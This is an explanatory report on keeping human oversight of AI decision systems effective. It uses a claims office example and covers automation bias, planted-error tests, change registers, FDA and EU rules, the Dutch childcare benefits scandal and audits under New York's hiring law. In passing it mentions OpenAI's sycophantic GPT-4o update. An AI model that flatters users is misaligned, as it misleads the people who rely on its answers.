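An investigator who rejected every flag would catch every planted error, so the office must also check whether investigators are rejecting correct flags. The risk of this is greater if the catch rate becomes a personal target. Ten investigators would also see only five planted flags each per quarter, which is far too few to judge any individual. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

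### Blind second review and review time

In a blind second review, a colleague examines the same file without seeing the flag or the first investigator's decision. This tests people on real errors, so it helps check whether the planted errors are realistic. It can also reveal correct flags that the first investigator rejected.

Having colleagues re-examine confirmed flags is an inefficient way to find rare mistakes. In the example, about 1% of confirmed flags are wrong in the first quarter and 3% in the later one. To detect that difference reliably, colleagues would have to re-examine more than 700 confirmed flags from each period, more than investigators confirm in a quarter. A colleague may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the first investigator.

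Review time is easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the case is more complicated. The second sign is more informative, since people also get faster as they get better at a job. Suppose investigators used to spend 5 minutes on a simple flag and 15 on a complicated one, and now spend 4 minutes on either. Greater skill might explain the drop from 5 minutes to 4, but probably not the drop from 15 to 4.

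Review time must include only the time spent reading, because the time between opening a case and closing it includes waiting. Even a measure of reading time can mislead, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Review time is best used to decide where to plant errors or send a second reviewer.

### The 802 developers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output by the number of proposed code changes merged into its software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI, but even by the study's more conservative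 main estimate, adopting and using AI raised a developer's output by about half.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the growth in changes. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as the company gave much of the work to AI reviewers. Because the total had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share of all changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

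Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they are right that a large increase in bad code should have led to more reversals. Another possible explanation is that the lost human reviews had rarely prevented anything serious.

But the reversal rate has the same weakness as the override rate, because someone must notice a fault before anyone can reverse it. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults. Developers can also repair a fault instead of reversing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for faults in new AI-written code. They say that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems, and that they cannot rule out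 harm to quality.

The study therefore shows that human review became thinner, but not whether the remaining reviewers catch fewer errors. The company could test this by planting harmless faults in proposed changes, then removing any that got through review before the code is released. This test would not measure how well review serves its other purpose of spreading knowledge of the code among the people who may later have to repair it.

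### Choosing a remedy

The tests can help an organisation to choose among remedies, because fatigue, overwork, automation bias and lost skill produce different patterns:

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators miss more planted errors late in the day | Fatigue | Breaks and rotation between tasks |
| They miss more in busy weeks | Caseload | A limit on flags per person |
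| They accept wrong flags but still find errors on claims without flags | Automation bias | Judging the claim before seeing the flag |
| They miss errors on both kinds of claim | Lost skill | Regular practice without flags |

**Judging first** counters automation bias most directly. The investigator records a finding, then sees the flag and may change the finding. Mitchell and colleagues cite experimental evidence that making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion can reduce overreliance, although people may like such systems less. Judging first also records how often the flag changes people's minds. But the investigator has to read the whole file, which takes up much of the time the flag was supposed to save. The office could require it for a random fifth of flags, and for all flags that would stop a payment completely.

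Rotating reviewers between sets of flags deals with fatigue but gives them no practice in working unaided. Investigators at the claims office already get that practice from the 200 random claims a month they check without seeing a score, as long as the office keeps flags off those claims too. Practice may not be enough, because the endoscopists in the Polish study still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Practice without feedback teaches little, so a colleague should re-examine some of the random claims and discuss with the investigator what they missed.

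A **limit on caseload** may be the most expensive remedy, but the software company's experience suggests it is sometimes necessary. As the load doubled, approvals without a comment roughly doubled too, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so thorough reviews did not increase with demand. If the claims office has more flags than its investigators can read properly, it should openly drop the least important ones. Otherwise investigators will confirm flags they haven't read, and the records will make it look as if those flags were checked.

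Training people about AI's weaknesses is cheaper, but there is little evidence that it is enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Making people answer for their decisions looks more promising. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. They propose "comprehension audits" for AI research, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. If they can't, that work stops until they can. The claims office could ask an investigator to explain a confirmed flag using only the case file. Nobody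 has yet shown that such audits improve review.

### Will people adapt, or better tools suffice?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They add that AI's abilities are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is less convincing for the claims office, where a flag is a single statement that an investigator can check against a file. The Norwegian trial is also some evidence that losses needn't last. But people adapt by finding out when they were wrong, and investigators seldom find out. Showing them the planted errors they missed would provide that feedback. If the objection is right, the office should then see its catch rate recover.

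Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better tools will solve the problem. They recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, but doubt that better explanations are enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them and a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

The objection is strongest where the tools have already improved results. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women. AI support raised cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%, without an increase in cancers discovered between screenings. An organisation could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for results like these.

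The same trade-off can make sense in the claims office. Suppose that better software reduces the share of wrong flags from 10% to 1%, and that investigators become less attentive because they rarely see a wrong flag, so they catch only 30% of them instead of 90%. Uncaught wrong flags fall from 1% to 0.7% of all flags, so claimants are better off even though the reviewers are worse. But if a faulty update then raises the share of wrong flags back to 10%, uncaught wrong flags will rise to 7% of all flags, seven times the share before the software improved.

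## Approving changes to the model and to the work around it

The claims office can find and undo a single faulty update, like the one that pushed the share of wrong flags back up to 10%, because it happens on a particular date. A series of small, sensible changes is harder to control because nobody decides on their combined effect. The office needs change control, meaning rules on who may alter the system or its workflow, which tests must come first, and how to undo a change. Those rules have to cover the whole series as well as each change in it.

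### How ten small changes add up

Suppose that investigators spend 15 minutes on a flagged claim, and that any change that cuts review time by 10% or more needs formal approval. Over two years, the office and its provider make ten changes that each cut it by 5%. The provider puts a summary at the top of each file and moves the payslips to a second tab. The manager drops a question from the checklist, and the IT department makes "confirm" the default button. Each change has a good reason, and none needs formal approval. After all ten, the review time is

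$$15 \times 0.95^{10} = 9.0 \text{ minutes}$$

| Changes so far | Cut since the last version | Cut since launch | Review time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 14.3 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% (9.75%) | 13.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 12.9 |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 9.0 |

Nobody proposed a 40% cut at the start, so the office never asked whether investigators could still catch wrong flags in nine minutes.

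The office should therefore judge each change against the original baseline as well as the last version. Under that rule, the third change would have needed approval. The office need not have refused it, since a better-organised file may save time harmlessly, but someone should have planted errors to find out whether it did. The approver can then allow further small changes up to a new limit on the total change since launch. With a limit of 20%, the next approval would be due at the fifth change.

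### Why reasonable changes drift

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had launched it despite years of evidence that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had not expected any damage. When they found some, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. After the next safe flight, their judgement seemed right, so they came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules.

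A claims office can treat an alarm the same way. The hit rate drops, somebody finds a plausible explanation, no scandal follows, and the lower rate becomes normal. The office would have even less warning than NASA, whose engineers could inspect the seals after a flight, because few people ever look at a wrong payment again.

The engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In this model, managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation. When a system has several layers of protection, weakening one has no visible effect, so people can't see how close they are to the limit.

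Suppose investigators catch 90% of wrong flags, and a payments clerk catches 90% of those they miss. Of 100 wrong flags, one gets through. If a change to the screen lowers the investigators' catch rate to 50%, five get through. Five also get through if, instead, a change to the clerk's checklist lowers the clerk's rate to 50%. If both happen, 25 get through. Each department could test its own change while the other layer still caught 90%, so neither test would show that the two changes together let 25 through.

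Rasmussen's model doesn't give the position of the limit or the speed of the drift. With an AI system, the limit can also move. A nine-minute review may be adequate until an update makes wrong flags more common or harder to spot.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about an accident in April 1994, when two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over about three years, the groups involved had adapted the written procedures to their own daily work. When they suddenly depended on one another, each acted as if the others were still following the rules. Snook called this slow drift of local practice away from written procedure "practical drift". The concept also fits a system that two organisations share. The provider may assume that investigators read the whole file before they confirm a flag, while the investigators assume that the provider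 has tested the flags well enough to make this unnecessary.

A stricter manual would not prevent this. Herrmann explains that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which depends more on conventions that develop gradually among colleagues. Managers therefore have to watch people work with a system to learn how they use it.

Vaughan and Snook both started from a disaster, so their studies can't show how often similar drift ends harmlessly or even improves the work. Dorothy Leonard-Barton's *Implementation as Mutual Adaptation of Technology and Organization* (1988) presents case studies of companies introducing new technical systems. She found that the technology almost never fitted at first, and that companies had to adapt both the technology and their own organisation, in large and small steps. A claims office that forbade all small changes would keep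 a system that fitted badly. But the systems Leonard-Barton studied were not retrained on records of the adapted work. When a provider retrains a model on such records, the model adapts to every shortcut, including those nobody approved.

### One register for every change

The ten changes in the example came from three places, and each place might have kept its own list. The office needs a single register, or nobody will be able to work out the total. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sorts changes into those to the model, to the surrounding system (including its prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives), to safeguards such as filters and thresholds, and to the organisation, such as who oversees the system. Changes by a supplier deserve their own heading because the office may not be able to refuse or reverse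 them. Some entries in the claims office's register might be:

| Type | Change | Expected effect | What might get worse | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain on last quarter's findings | 15 more errors found a month | The share found in one group | Restore the previous version |
| Prompt | Ask for shorter file summaries | One minute less per claim | Errors that the summary leaves out | Restore the old prompt |
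| Threshold | Show only the most certain flags | Fewer wrong flags | Errors that no longer get a flag | Restore the old threshold |
| Supplier | Replace the language model that writes the summaries | None | Anything that depends on the summaries | None, unless the contract provides one |
| Workflow | Drop the second reader for small sums | 40 staff hours saved a month | Small underpayments | Bring the reader back, if anyone still has the skill |

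### From proposal to release

1. **State the reason and the expected effect.** Whoever proposes the change writes down a figure before anyone tests it. If the result is far from the prediction, even in a good direction, the office has misunderstood the change and should find out why.

2. **Test it against the stated values.** For the claims office, this means running the new version on claims with known errors, which it can take from its random checks, and comparing the share of errors found in each group of claimants. It should run the launch version and the current version on the same claims. If the supplier may withdraw an old version, the office should save that version's outputs while it can. Changes that affect investigators need planted errors as well.

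3. **Run it without any effect on decisions.** The office repeats the silent run it did before launch, with staff still seeing the old scores. This doesn't work for a change to the workflow, because people have to do the work differently for it to have any effect. The office can rehearse such a change on copies of closed claims.

4. **Release it to a few people.** If two of the ten investigators use the new version, they will see about 40 of the 200 flags each month, and perhaps four of those will be wrong. That is too few to measure a catch rate, so a limited release can't replace the earlier tests. It does limit the damage and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The office should release one change at a time, or it won't know which one caused a problem.

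5. **Try the way back.** Before the full release, someone should actually switch to the old version and process some claims with it. The register should also mark which records date from the new version, so that the provider can leave them out of the training data if the change turns out to be a mistake.

6. **Compare the result with the prediction**, and add the change to the total since launch.

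The office must set the pass mark before the test and may not simply repeat a failed test. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing each attempt by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. Reaching the pass mark should not guarantee release either. OpenAI adopted this principle after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### Workarounds as unapproved changes

Staff also change the work without proposing anything. A workaround is a deliberate way of doing a task that the organisation did not plan or allow. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes truck drivers whose automatic braking reacts needlessly when cars join the motorway in front of them. Some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that briefly pauses the braking and then restores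 it. But if drivers press the button at every junction, the system needs a permanent change.

The same reasoning applies to decisions about people. Herrmann gives the example of a system that wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of benefit fraud. Overruling the system case by case would help those claimants but would not fix the cause. Frequent, similar interventions call for a change, but an occasional one does not. For this to work, the organisation must record interventions, and the people who often intervene should help decide what to change. Herrmann reached these conclusions by analysing examples and did not test them in workplaces.

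Suppose investigators keep entering a false employer number because the form won't accept a claimant with two jobs. The office could require a register entry whenever staff use the same workaround more than, say, 20 times in a month. It must then decide whether to repair the form, approve the workaround, or stop it because it skips a necessary check. Repairing the form may also keep the model from learning from the false numbers. If managers punish staff for reporting workarounds, staff will stop reporting them but continue to use them.

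### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed public rules for approving a series of changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without seeking a new authorisation.

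The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts: a description of the changes; a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version (2025) keeps these parts. It also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

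The 2024 version's advice is close to the rule about two baselines. It recommends that manufacturers compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version, test changes together as well as separately, and describe their cumulative impact. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same type, and must keep the device within its intended use.

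US law also prevents a similar drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device's manufacturer must show equivalence to the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The manufacturer can use a modified version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

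The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law if it sells the device. The FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking a court injunction.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies a more general test to changes made after a system is on the market or in use. Such a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include many used to make decisions about jobs, education and public benefits, and the rules for them apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

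Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will keep using it. For systems that continue to learn, this does not apply to changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, including Article 43, but the European Commission's online text of the article does not yet show the amendments. Anyone relying on the exception would need to check the current wording.

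This exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the provider may do the checking. According to a guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, the provider of a system for granting public aid assesses its own system, without an outside body. The provider would then also judge whether its list of planned changes was acceptable.

CERRE tests the definition of a substantial modification on an invented retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide on promotions, feeds it staff records and adds an analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. It would then legally become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The answer is less clear if the retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or changes the weights and the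 cut-off on a settings page that the vendor supplied. It is also unclear if the vendor replaces the underlying model. Much depends on which changes the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, so a provider that describes its plans broadly has more room to change the system later. Even for a limited release, it can be unclear whether it counts as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system.

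| | FDA change plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews planned changes | The FDA | For benefits systems, the provider |
| Point of comparison | The original device and the last version | The initial conformity assessment |
| Many small changes | The plan should describe their cumulative impact | No separate periodic check |
| Information for users | Labelling and notices about relevant updates | Few rules on how organisations notify one another of changes |

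CERRE suggests that the EU could add a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would increase the compliance burden.

### What the two designs leave out

Both designs focus on the product, so they can miss changes in working practice. If a hospital halves the time that doctors spend on each result, the manufacturer has not modified its device and has no reason to use its change plan. In the EU, high-risk systems require human oversight, so a change that weakens it might be relevant. But the law defines a substantial modification as a change *to an AI system*, and shortening a checklist does not clearly count as one. It would help if official guidance covered new oversight arrangements, as CERRE recommends. For now, an office could make most of the ten changes in the example without giving any regulator a clear reason to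 look at them.

Another gap arises when one system relies on the outputs of a different one. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risks before surgery, and a second uses those estimates to set the threshold for alarms on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it, as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now go off too late or too often, although nobody has changed the second system and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. A hospital that listed each system's inputs in its register would at least know which other systems to test again.

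If a supplier updates a model without telling the deployer, the deployer can't approve the change. According to CERRE, the AI Act contains little guidance on how organisations should tell one another about modifications. The FDA expects manufacturers to explain how they will inform users of relevant changes, but its rules do not cover a claims office. Such an office has to use its contract to secure notice of changes, a version that stays fixed and continued access to the old version, and it may be too small a customer to get them.

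The office can still look for silent changes itself, for example by running the same 200 closed claims through the system every week and comparing the results with the previous week's. If the score is an ordinary calculation, identical claims should get identical scores, so even one difference would mean that something had changed. A language model's results may vary slightly from run to run. If 2% of its flags normally differ, the office should expect about four differences a week, and ten or more would occur by chance only about once in two and a half years. This test would show that something had changed but not whether the change was harmful, and it could miss changes that affect only new kinds of claim.

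### The cost of slow approval

Careful approval takes time, and delay can harm people too. AESIA reports that assessments of medical devices in Spain have usually taken 6 to 12 months, and recently up to 18. These figures are for full assessments, not single updates, but a provider might put off an improvement that required a full assessment because it would take so long.

Each month of delay in fixing the faulty update from the start of this section would expose about 13 more claimants to a wrong decision. At 200 flags a month, about 14 wrong ones get past the investigators, and a fix would reduce this to one or two.

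Much of this conflict disappears if the office has a tested way to return to the earlier version. It can then switch back the same day, which protects claimants while the fix is tested properly. Switching back isn't always possible, because the earlier version may have a security flaw or apply a benefit rule that is no longer in force. The office then needs an emergency route in which a named person releases the fix after a short test, and withdraws it after, say, 14 days unless it has passed the full procedure. The register should show how often people use this route. If half of all changes go through it, the normal procedure is too slow or people are avoiding it.

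CERRE argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, because providers might otherwise stop improving their systems. Companies that would benefit from this reading, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the paper's series, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. The argument still has some force, because a burdensome procedure encourages people to divide a large change into small ones or use workarounds, and both make the total change harder to see.

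The office can avoid some of this by matching the effort to the possible harm and to how hard the change would be to undo. It could correct a spelling mistake on the form the same day, with only a line in the register. Dropping the second reader deserves more scrutiny than its small effect on review time suggests, because after a year there may be nobody left who can do the job. The office could also avoid repeating some tests. Under the official guide to EU product rules, as CERRE notes, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. In a feedback loop, however, the office should check its map of the loop for paths from the change to an aspect before treating that aspect as unaffected.

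## Auditing the whole loop

Rules on changes to a system don't protect anyone if staff bypass them, and the people who run the system are badly placed to notice. An audit is an examination by someone who doesn't run the system. An auditor who examines only the model may approve it while the organisation using it violates its own stated values.

### How the model can pass

Suppose that in September the score selects 500 claims from group A and 500 from group B, and that both groups' claims contain the same number of errors. An auditor who tests the model finds that it treats the groups equally. Investigators then write to 150 people in each group asking for more documents, and the office stops payment if nothing arrives within 14 days. Fifteen people in group A miss the deadline, compared with 75 in group B, where many people read the letter in a second language. The office therefore stops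 five times as many payments in group B, which no test of that model could reveal.

The next model may be worse. If the office records every stopped payment as an error, the training data will contain 60 more of these false errors from group B than from group A, and the next model will probably score group B's claims higher.

### What to collect

The auditor should take records directly from the systems that hold them, because a manager who selects the documents may leave out the awkward ones.

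| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Loop map | Paths that staff describe but the map omits |
| Change register | Changes in the software or the work that nobody registered |
| Targets, bonuses and budgets | Anyone who gains when the system finds more errors |
| Override data | Differences between teams, and movement since launch, alongside the results of planted errors |
| Random-check results | Errors that the score missed, by group |
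| Complaints and appeals | Those that people abandoned or sent too late, as well as those they won |
| Interviews with staff | Workarounds, and warnings that staff gave |
| Interviews with affected people | Whether they understood the letters, and what a stopped payment did to them |

The auditor should choose the interviewees, partly at random, and include former staff and people who have stopped claiming. The audit should also cover budgets, because a department may have promised savings that it can deliver only by finding more errors.

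### Tracing a sample of decisions

A random sample of 60 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one case of any fault that affects 5% of claims. But only about three of those 60 would be claims that investigators had checked. The auditor should therefore draw 60 from each of several groups, such as unchecked claims, checked claims that the office paid, and claims on which it stopped payment. For each one, the auditor would:

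1. Find the claim as it arrived, and recalculate its score with the version in use that day.
2. Establish why the office selected it or passed it over, what the investigator saw, and what the investigator did.
3. Follow the letters, deadlines and payments, and ask the claimant what happened next.
4. Find out where the result went afterwards, including the training data, the hit rate and the claimant's next score.

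A break in the trail is itself an audit finding. The auditor should also work backwards from some complaints, since a random sample can easily miss a rare but serious harm.

### Reconstructing what changed

Suppose the office stopped 40 payments in March and the 90 described above in September. The auditor lists every change between the two dates, using the register, the provider's release notes, old versions of forms and letters, and changes in the law. Two look relevant. A new model version led investigators to send 300 letters instead of 200, and the manager cut the deadline from 28 days to 14.

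The auditor can rerun the March claims through the September model. Nobody can rerun the deadline, but the dates on the March replies show how many people answered between day 15 and day 28 and would have missed the shorter one. Combining these gives four cases:

| Model | Deadline | Letters | Share who miss it | Payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 28 days | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| September | 28 days | 300 | 20% | 60 |
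| March | 14 days | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| September | 14 days | 300 | 30% | 90 |

Each change alone would have stopped 20 more payments, but together they stopped 50 more. Testing each change separately would miss the extra ten, which come from combining them. The calculation assumes that the people the new model selects answer letters about as fast as the others, and the auditor should check this assumption.

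### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the final amount later. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), and the government resigned over the affair.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, used a model to choose which applications its staff should check before payment. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the model gave every new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1 each month. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without seeing the score or the reason for selection. A new applicant sometimes waited months for money. Toeslagen wrongly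 corrected the allowance if a parent didn't send documents or if it failed to record them properly.

Toeslagen retrained the model on the results of these checks. If Toeslagen labelled the wrongly corrected applications as incorrect, the model learned from the department's own filing mistakes.

Toeslagen also trained the model on some randomly selected applications. It therefore had versions of two safeguards recommended earlier, random checks and reviewers who can't see the score. But neither affected what happened to parents after selection, and hiding the reason for selection made it harder to answer their questions. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong often got no answer.

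One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Its influence shrank as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and Toeslagen dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted errors. The loop did correct itself here, as one would expect when scores are too high, but only after Toeslagen had used the indicator for at least two and a half years. The data protection authority later judged that use discriminatory.

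The Dutch Ministry of Finance admitted in a letter that Toeslagen had evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield, but had paid too little attention to the model's purpose and overall output. Toeslagen did not properly examine the output until late 2019, when the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications turned out to come disproportionately from people with low incomes, single parents and people without Dutch nationality. An auditor could have done this simple count in the model's first month.

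### The warning that auditors missed

Some parents came under suspicion in another way. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known as CAF, to pursue organised fraud, often through childcare agencies. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal and technical standards at Toeslagen, wrote a memo about one of its cases. She judged that the tax authority had acted reprehensibly and advised it to compensate the parents.

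PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) traces what happened to the memo. Toeslagen's managers discussed it at an away day and set up two working groups. But they insisted that parents produce evidence before receiving any compensation, and talks with the parents' lawyer broke down. Nobody sent the memo to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the filing system. It also had no date, author or addressee.

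In autumn 2018 the tax authority's internal auditors looked for documents about the case. They searched file and folder names but not the contents, and missed the memo. The central government's audit service learned of the memo two days before publishing its own report in March 2020, and left it out because it added nothing to the answer to the question the service had set itself. Parliament received the memo only in November 2020.

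A simple question had worked better in June 2019, when the state secretary, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. A colleague passed the question on to Palmen, who sent the memo the same day. The government later agreed, in written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that following her advice would have prevented much suffering.

### What the investigators established

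The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its investigation after a tip-off in April 2017. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that Toeslagen had unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities. It also found that using nationality in the risk model and in the search for organised fraud was unlawful and discriminatory.

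In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not hold data on second nationalities or use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected this in April 2019. The regulator visited the offices, demanded documents and inspected the systems, but it still could not verify how the model had used nationality in the first three years, because Toeslagen had not documented the model's training before March 2016. An employee had also deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules, and one result survived only because a colleague still had a copy.

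The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of parliament's first inquiry, examined enforcement. It criticised the pursuit of parents as a group and an "all or nothing" approach in which a small error could cost parents the whole allowance. It also criticised the label of malice or gross negligence, which denied parents payment plans. The law had no hardship clause, and the administrative courts upheld its harsh application for years. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles and the regulator's investigation was about nationality, so each covered only part of the loop.

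The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a second inquiry with a wider remit, blamed all three branches of government, including parliament itself. It found that budget cuts had led departments to rely on business cases, in which recovering wrongly paid benefits gave them a reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none.

### Separating the model from law and policy

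The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how several processes treated people of foreign and Dutch descent, using data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published the results as odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds of selection, or of another bad outcome, for people of foreign descent divided by the odds for people of Dutch descent, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

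| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule for high allowances with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF investigations | 16.10 | None (programme ended) |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The model had a large disparity, but the CAF investigations had a larger one. The ratios do not adjust for income or for how often applications contained errors, so they cannot show how much of each gap came from bias.

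The model influenced who faced a check and a delay, while law and policy determined what an error cost. A parent with an allowance of €10,000 who couldn't document €500 of the childcare costs might repay about €500 under a proportionate rule, but could owe all €10,000 under "all or nothing". A parent caught up in a CAF investigation could have owed the full sum even without the model. A proportionate rule would not have stopped the model from discriminating, but an error would have ruined far fewer people.

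### Local Law 144 in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed audit mandate. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 30% of men and 24% of women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.8.

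For tools that produce a score, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half from each of two groups, and 250 from each group score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the 100 highest scorers are all from one group and the employer interviews only them, nobody from the other group gets an interview.

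The rules also leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Some auditors do more than the rules require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds governance and risk assessment to the statistics. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits under the law and found problems with the data, the metrics and the range of groups included. Their company sells auditing software, so it has an interest in stricter rules.

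Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit, so we can't tell from this count how many broke the law.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city's consumer and worker protection department had already reviewed, and identified 17 potential violations where the department had found very few. Most of the staff's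 test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports three correctly routed calls out of 12 and two real complaints in two years.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more compliant employers. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them, so the low number is poor evidence of compliance. The review also didn't measure whether hiring had become fairer.

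### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines government algorithms directly. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced an audit framework and called for continuous monitoring. The framework has five perspectives: governance, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. It is broader than a bias test, but it doesn't require an auditor to follow a decision back into the training data.

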